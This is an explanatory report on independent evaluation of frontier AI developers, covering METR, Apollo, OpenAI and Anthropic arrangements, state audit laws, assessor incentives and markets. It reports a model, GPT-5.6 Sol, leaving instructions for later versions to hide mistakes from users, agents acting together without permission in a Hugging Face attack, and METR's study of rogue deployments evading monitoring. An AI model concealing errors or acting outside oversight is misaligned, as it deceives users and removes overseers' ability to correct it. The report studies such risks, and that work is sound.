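Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to assess training runs as well as models. They could look at what the training rewarded and when any deceptive behaviour first appeared. OpenAI has already found such behaviour while training GPT-5.6 Sol, which left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users, according to a Russian news report, The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

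Apollo Research argues that spotting deception takes different skills from building models, though it accepts that developers understand their own training runs far better than any outsider could. Companies have little commercial reason to develop those skills, whereas an outside group can develop them and use them at several companies. An outsider can also examine sensitive material and publish only a conclusion, which makes the developer's safety claims more believable without revealing its secrets. Apollo adds that pooling expertise only works if such assessments become normal across the industry, because one cooperative company would not give an outside group enough work to learn from.

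### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried out a broader kind of assessment in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies instead of individual models, so METR can repeat it at regular intervals whether or not anyone releases a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered February 16 to March 16. It worked as follows:

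1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw "chain of thought", the text a model writes while working through a problem.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving.
3. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and the results of David Rein's three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system.
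4. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to block it.

The main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence under means (what harmful things the agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them).

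METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that to change considerably within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. The Hugging Face attack came four months after the assessment window closed. It fits the first part of METR's conclusion fairly well, since hundreds of agents acted together without permission and OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended. However, those agents were taking part in a test, while METR's assessment was about agents that companies use for their own work.

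According to a redaction statement at the top of the report, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. This is useful, but METR itself judged what was important, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR also let each company leave silently until that company had approved the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The option to withdraw if the findings looked bad may have made the four remaining companies more open with METR, but it also makes the published sample less reliable. If a company with especially weak safeguards had left, the report would have made the industry look safer than it was.

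METR says it agreed to this because it depends on good relationships with the companies. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a government deciding which company to inspect first would want them. Even so, the companies gave METR more direct access and more editorial freedom than outside evaluators had received before.

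### How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment covered only Anthropic. It examined how much faster the company was improving its models because it used AI to do the research. This affects how much warning governments will have, because dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly speeds up AI development.

Anthropic had addressed this question in its own risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, wording and lack of detail. For METR's review, Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's report relied substantially on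 evidence the public could not see.

The gap between public and private versions mattered again in August. In its public risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above it. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of what Anthropic believed.

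From August 12 to October 29, METR staff had much deeper access to Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, headcount, internal surveys and records of how much Anthropic's staff used AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff on topics agreed in advance. Two Anthropic researchers met frequently with METR and helped with the analysis. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a small number of cases because it was too sensitive.

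METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale even if they took different tests. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

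That figure depends on the method of analysis, and Bot Mutiny's summary gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

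With internal access, METR estimated a higher speed-up than the 1.7 in Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR's figure included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could have seen steady progress with a single jump when Mythos arrived. An observatory could not have determined whether that impression was correct.

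METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would still be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

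Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. Suppose half of a 100-day project is work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish. The project would then take about 54 days, which is less than twice as fast, even if staff are right about their own work.

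METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in computing power, data or research ideas that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as new information came in, and it was not confident in this finding. The overall estimate may be too high, because Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check and the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low if some growth rates are still rising or further automation speeds up research again.

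These results have consequences under Anthropic's own safety policy. According to Mowshowitz, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. The earlier outside estimate makes it harder for the company to choose a convenient interpretation of its own figures.

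### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data METR had seen. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right fully by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that the report did not give the public enough to judge the evidence independently, so readers had to trust METR far more than was ideal. This reliance matters more than usual because METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden material.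 Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that there was some disagreement within METR's team.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was trying to measure.

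This is a strong argument for keeping research methods out of a public report. It also suited a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public and had much to lose if rivals caught up. Readers cannot tell how much each reason contributed without seeing the redacted passages. The argument is much weaker for withholding those passages from a government that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress ask to see the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's idea of subpoenaing it.

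### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's programme has three tiers of access, and six METR staff have the highest. McCandlish says the assessment of research speed began well before this programme and is separate from it. The assessment is still a useful guide to what Anthropic is willing to show outsiders and what it lets them publish.

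OpenAI had run a smaller trial in the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new weaknesses. According to the article, OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

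On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
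- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after the main training.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The first and third claims cover training and internal use, periods that tests of a finished model miss.

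The table compares METR's assessment at Anthropic with the summer trial and Apollo's project at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2.5 full-time equivalents | Two researchers | Six people |
| Duration | August 12 to October 29, 2026 | July 21 to August 11, 2026 | Four months |
| Access | Scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, surveys, about 15 interviews | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, using OpenAI's devices on its premises | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff |
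| Scope | How far AI speeds up research | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents | Whether models could subvert their developers undetected |
| Publication rights | A public version of the full report | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report | Two reports giving methods, conclusions and limitations |
| Redaction rights | Anthropic may remove any non-public information; METR may disclose this and say whether findings depend on it | OpenAI may remove sensitive information; the evaluators may not independently disclose this | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

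OpenAI's redaction terms improved between the summer and November. In the summer trial, evaluators could not tell readers on their own authority that OpenAI had removed something. Under the November terms, Apollo can do so, and can also explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction simply because it dislikes a finding. This protection is valuable but hard to enforce, because most evidence from inside an AI company is confidential and OpenAI could usually find an acceptable reason to remove an embarrassing passage.

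Another term lets Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds a gap in the records. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only the refusal and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company considerable control over unrecorded facts, which are often what an evaluator most needs staff to explain.

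### The dispute over access

Critics soon complained that OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. If someone not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

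Von Arx also objected that "Nobody has access to internal Slack". At most technology companies, staff discuss problems in internal messages long before anyone writes a formal report. An evaluator who can read those messages can discover problems nobody thought to mention, whereas requesting particular documents requires already suspecting what is wrong.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but agrees that it does not fulfil the pledge. He notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's promise, which he takes as a sign that the company is retreating from the stronger commitment. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

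OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI is right that there are no standards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's government department ISED, proposes general principles for what evaluators should disclose, but these cover reporting results rather than access to a company. Even without a standard, "employee-like" access can be compared with the access employees have. Most employees can talk to colleagues without asking permission and can read ordinary internal messages, so on a plain reading of the term, OpenAI has not yet kept its promise.

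Companies have a serious case for limiting what outsiders see, because evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, especially since the same organisation may work at several companies. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, add that evaluators also have information to protect. If a developer sees an evaluator's unpublished test questions, it can train its models on them and make the test useless.

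Evaluators can also have security problems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public AI models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they accessed no sensitive information in either case. Still, a group that holds confidential data from several frontier developers would be an attractive target for a hostile government or a competitor.

These concerns justify strictly controlling what information leaves the building more than they justify limiting what evaluators can see inside it. In the summer trial, both evaluators were accompanied on site and used computers that OpenAI supplied and that never left its premises. These measures protected OpenAI's code while letting the evaluators read it. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few of its own people as practical and excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating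 it. OpenAI could give a few such people access to its Slack without greatly increasing the risk of a leak, since thousands of its employees already have access.

Independence is a separate problem from access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should give less weight to a reassuring report from a supplier than to one from an organisation that has nothing to sell to the developer.

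### Bank examiners

Embedded evaluators resemble bank examiners in some ways. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. They see confidential records, talk to staff and track the bank's risks as they change. But the examiners are public officials, and federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. The agency can also order a bank to change its practices, fine it and remove its executives.

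AI evaluators get only what companies agree to give them. Anthropic could decline to show METR its most sensitive information, and The Geek reports that OpenAI may restrict Apollo's access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property. Evaluators can publish a complaint about a refusal if their agreement allows it, but they cannot compel an answer. They also know that a company may not invite them back, whereas a bank has no such choice about its examiners.

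Bank examiners tell the public less than METR does. Their reports and ratings are confidential, and federal rules bar even the bank from disclosing its own rating. This secrecy does less harm than redacting a METR report does, because the examiners' full findings go to an authority with the power to act on them. When Anthropic redacts a METR report, only Anthropic and METR know the full findings, and METR can't make Anthropic act on them if it doesn't want to.

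Legal power to inspect a company has not always been enough to uncover its problems. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office, although the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important data about the trades from its reports to the agency. AI companies could also withhold important data from evaluators who see only selected records, which is a good reason to let evaluators search the records themselves.

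The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 had a different cause. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Embedded evaluators are likely to have a worse version of this problem. The Fed could have forced Silicon Valley Bank to act sooner, but METR could only tell Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate in May and wait for the next report.

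Banks also have settled rules on matters such as how much capital they must hold, so examiners can tell whether a bank complies. No comparable rule sets how fast a company may let AI speed up its research, or how reliably its monitors must catch a disobedient agent, so METR and Apollo have to choose many of their own questions and decide what counts as a worrying answer. Their early work could help governments write such rules.

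A government could improve on the present arrangements without the full powers of a bank supervisor. It could require developers to give a regulator the unredacted version of every outside assessment and to respond to each finding by a set date. The regulator would then see the evidence that Anthropic withheld in November, and competitors would learn nothing new. But the regulator would need staff who can understand a hundred pages of data on model training, and most people with that knowledge now work for the companies or the evaluators.

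## Licensed private assessors and who pays them

A government that cannot hire enough experts could license private assessors and make developers buy their services. Hadfield and Clark first proposed this idea in 2019 and give the fullest account of it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). No government had adopted the whole design by late 2026, but Illinois and California had passed laws containing parts of it, and six technology companies had promised to hire outside auditors. The hardest problem is payment, because an assessor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient.

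### The technical and democratic deficits

Voters can demand safe AI, but somebody has to turn that demand into tests and thresholds. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and regulators lack the knowledge to do this quickly enough, and call this the technical deficit. The deficit may be smaller in some countries than in others. A Chinese standard, for example, already requires a generative model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Nobody yet knows how these precise rules affect the quality and cost of the models.

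Western governments have mostly left the details of AI governance to private standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees consist largely of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. This worked for screw threads and steel rails, where few people outside the industry cared which design won. But AI standards raise political questions, such as how much discrimination to tolerate in hiring software or how much public risk to accept for faster progress. Leaving these questions to people whom voters cannot remove creates what Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit. The public also has to buy most ISO standards to read them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

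### How a regulatory market would work

In a regulatory market, the government would choose the goals and private firms would work out how to reach them. Hadfield and Clark use the example of preventing people from using frontier models to make biological weapons:

1. The government announces a goal and a deadline. The goal might be high confidence that even the best known attacks cannot make a model help terrorists produce certain toxins.
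2. A group of experts appointed by the government examines firms that apply for a licence. It decides what counts as "high confidence" and updates its judgement as attacks improve.
3. By the deadline, every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed assessor. The developer chooses the assessor, pays it and may switch to another.
4. The assessor tests the developer's models and sets technical requirements. It could also fine the developer, so it would have more power than an ordinary auditor.
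5. The government checks how well each assessor is meeting the goal, and can suspend or revoke the licences of those that fall short.

Assessors would compete on price and efficiency, but they should not be able to compete by offering weaker oversight, because any assessor that missed the government's goal would lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope this market would draw investors and engineers into building better tests, which they think governments are bad at building. An assessor could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer could satisfy several governments through one contract.

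The design depends heavily on the fifth step. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need technical experts, but point out that it might have to supervise only five or ten assessors instead of a thousand companies. That would reduce the government's work much more in an industry such as banking than in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. They also warn that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of assessors. An assessor with so few possible clients might lose a third of its income if one left.

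Anthropic, Clark's company, would have to buy these services. This matters when judging a design that lets developers choose their own assessors, although the design would also place Anthropic under more oversight than it has now.

### Illinois and California

Illinois was the first American state to make developers hire auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the earlier California and New York laws on frontier AI do not require such audits.

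Under the Illinois Act, large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and update it every year. LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act.

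Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The audits should expose a company that ignores its own plan. But the company writes the plan, so it could commit to modest safeguards and pass by carrying them out. In a regulatory market, the government would instead decide how much safety the company had to achieve.

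California, by contrast, will approve assessors but does not require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must describe the tests and metrics they propose to use, and the agency must consider their expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest.

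Designated organisations will report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The law sets no safety goal for AI models and the assessors will propose the measures, so it does more to address the technical deficit than the democratic one.

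AB 1405 regulates AI auditing more broadly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Anyone will be able to report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders. In 2025 the agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

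Legislators weakened one of AB 1405's safeguards before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward could therefore still have a reason to please it.

Illinois developers will need auditors from the day California's criteria are due, a year before California has to open its registry. Firms that no state has approved may therefore carry out the first audits.

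### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems
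- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee repairs

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and acknowledged that putting these steps into law might eventually make sense. For now the Accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no testing method. The four promises do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

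The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the companies' freedom to choose auditors who need no government licence, because this avoids the usual faults of licensing. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. That would give the Accord some force, but the promises are worded so loosely that a company could hire a weak auditor without breaking them.

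| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an assessor? | Large ones must, every year from 2028 | No | Six companies have promised to |
| Who sets the safety goals? | The developer, in a plan whose topics the law lists | Assessors propose the measures | Each company |
| Does a government approve the assessor? | The bill's summary lists no licence | Yes | No |
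| Who chooses the assessor? | The developer | The developer | The company |
| Who can act on a failure? | The attorney general, against the developer | The state agency, against the assessor | Possibly the Federal Trade Commission |

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would bring licensed assessors into federal law. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the licensing model, helped draft the bill, according to CNBC (2026). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) also names Fathom as the source of the California bill.

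### Choosing between a strict and a lenient assessor

In all three arrangements the developer picks its own assessor. An example with invented figures shows why this matters. A developer's finished model has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. A strict assessor would find such a fault 90 per cent of the time, and a lenient one 30 per cent. Each charges $2 million. If the assessor finds a fault, the developer must delay the release, at a cost of $100 million.

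The developer's expected cost of delay depends on which assessor it hires:

strict: 0.2 × 0.9 × $100 million = $18 million

lenient: 0.2 × 0.3 × $100 million = $6 million

The lenient assessor saves the developer $12 million, six times the fee, so the strict assessor could not win the contract even if it charged nothing.

Releasing a faulty model may also cost the developer money through lawsuits and lost customers. The chance of releasing one is 2 per cent with the strict assessor and 14 per cent with the lenient one. If the fault would cost the developer $50 million, the extra 12 percentage points of risk add $6 million to its expected losses. Choosing the lenient assessor still leaves it $6 million better off on average. If the same fault would do $1 billion of harm to the public, that choice adds $120 million to the public's expected losses. With these figures, the developer would prefer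 the strict assessor only if releasing a fault cost it more than the $100 million delay.

California forbids designated assessors to accept fees that depend on their findings. This rule is sensible, but it would not change the example, because both assessors already charge a flat fee and the developer can choose not to hire the strict one again.

Legal rewards for passing an assessment can make the problem worse. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, describe an Ohio bill under which a court would presume that a developer took reasonable care if it had submitted to a licensed assessor, unless the other side proved otherwise. Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield see this as a way to create demand for assessments. It probably would, but it would also reduce developers' expected liability for releasing a faulty system, and so make lenient assessors more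 attractive. An early version of California's bill would have gone further by giving certified developers civil immunity, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final law is much safer because it makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in court.

### Changing the incentive

Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence. Suppose leniency wins an assessor one more client, worth $2 million a year, and its licence is worth $10 million in future business. Leniency is profitable unless the government has more than a 20 per cent chance each year of catching the assessor and revoking its licence. An agency with few technical staff would struggle to catch lenient assessors that often.

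If a public office picks each developer's assessor at random from the licensed list, an assessor can't win more work by being lenient. But a lazy assessor gets as much work as a diligent one, so the office has to repeat some of the tests and penalise assessors that missed faults. Frequent reassignment would expose a developer's secrets to many firms, so an assignment might have to last several years.

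Under a pooled-fee system, every developer pays into a common fund, which pays the assessors. This does little if developers can still choose their assessors, because the fund pays whichever ones they pick. If assessors are also assigned at random, a developer can neither hire a friendly one nor withhold payment from a critical one. Public funding has the same advantage and also frees assessors from depending on the industry as a whole, but legislators can cut their budget.

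### Evidence from finance, aviation and pollution

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank could show a deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Hadfield and Clark emphasise that the agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and faced no formal government oversight. This is compatible with the payment problem, since agencies had a reason to be generous and little to fear if they were. The agencies also made honest mistakes about house prices, so the case cannot show how much damage the payment system did.

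In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to structured finance securities. Congress reduced this to a study in the final law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board.

Aviation is an example of what can happen when a government spends too little on its own checks. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Hadfield and Clark, government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes that the agency's oversight was inadequate and badly underfunded.

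The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013. Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particulates. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

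The economists worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, while other technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

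This is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty, although the trial changed several things at once and so can't isolate the effect of random assignment. Checking assessors' work would be harder for AI. A technician can measure a chimney again in an afternoon, but repeating an assessment of a frontier model may take weeks and require expertise that few people have. A regulator could still have a second team repeat a sample of each assessor's tests, and it would have far fewer than 473 companies to cover.

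### Where evaluators got their money in 2026

Funding for evaluators grew quickly in 2026. In August, METR announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round the same month and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Both are still small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands.

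Because METR relies on donations, it doesn't have to please clients. But donors can have a stake in the industry too. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety research, also led an early investment round in Anthropic. Donors may also stop giving, which would be a serious problem for a body that had to conduct audits every year.

Anthropic has chosen to pay one of its evaluators directly. It is bringing in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. The company said that there is no settled system for funding such work and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to CNBC. Accenture also formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models, so an unfavourable report could hurt Accenture's own sales. From 2029, California's independence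 rules might prevent a firm in that position from doing audits the law covers.

### Insurance and investors

Insurers could also put a price on AI risk by charging careless developers more. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers raise premiums for companies with poor security or refuse to cover them. A rising premium would be a sign to outsiders that an insurer had seen something worrying. But Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price the risk until governments settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

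The main objection is that an extreme loss would exceed any insurer's capital. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover against a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. The insurer's expected payout is $1 million a year, whether the catastrophe would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion, so the premium doesn't reflect losses above the limit. Catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a stated disaster happens, could add capital but not nearly enough. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also note that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims across several industries at once.

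Investors can price risk if companies disclose it. Moreira Tomei and colleagues express the value of an AI investment as

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely returns might vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of risk. Suppose two developers each expect to earn $10 billion, but σ is $2 billion for one and $6 billion for the other. If λ is 0.5, the first is worth $9 billion to the investor and the second $7 billion. Disclosing incidents and test results would help investors tell the two apart, and the riskier developer would find it harder to raise money. However, the formula counts harm to other people only if the company has to pay for it. A catastrophe that bankrupted a developer would cost its shareholders no more than the value of their shares, however much damage it did to everyone else.

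## How a prediction market produces a probability

Insurance premiums and share prices contain some information about AI risk, but people buy insurance and shares for other reasons. A prediction market is meant to produce that information. An ordinary market can do so if several people know something useful and others will bet against them. If only one person knows anything useful, there may be no trading unless a sponsor subsidizes it. Forecasting tournaments don't involve betting, and the best have been at least as accurate as markets.

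### Trading through an order book

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, which lists the prices at which people are offering to trade. Suppose the order book for the break-in contract, which pays $1 if an official body confirms a break-in by a developer's AI agent, looks like this:

| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 200 contracts at 29 cents | 200 contracts at 31 cents |
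| 400 contracts at 25 cents | 300 contracts at 35 cents |
| 500 contracts at 20 cents | 500 contracts at 45 cents |
| | 400 contracts at 60 cents |

Readers usually take the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, here 30 cents, as the price. A seller does not need to own a contract first. If a buyer pays 31 cents, the seller puts up the other 69 cents, and whoever is right takes the whole dollar.

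Now suppose the law allows trading by the employee who has read the incident log and thinks the chance is 80 per cent. She buys the three cheapest lots, which gives her 1,000 contracts for $392. She expects them to pay $800 on average, a profit of $408. The cheapest remaining offer is now 60 cents, and the midpoint has risen to about 45 cents. She will keep buying until she runs out of money or the price reaches 80 cents.

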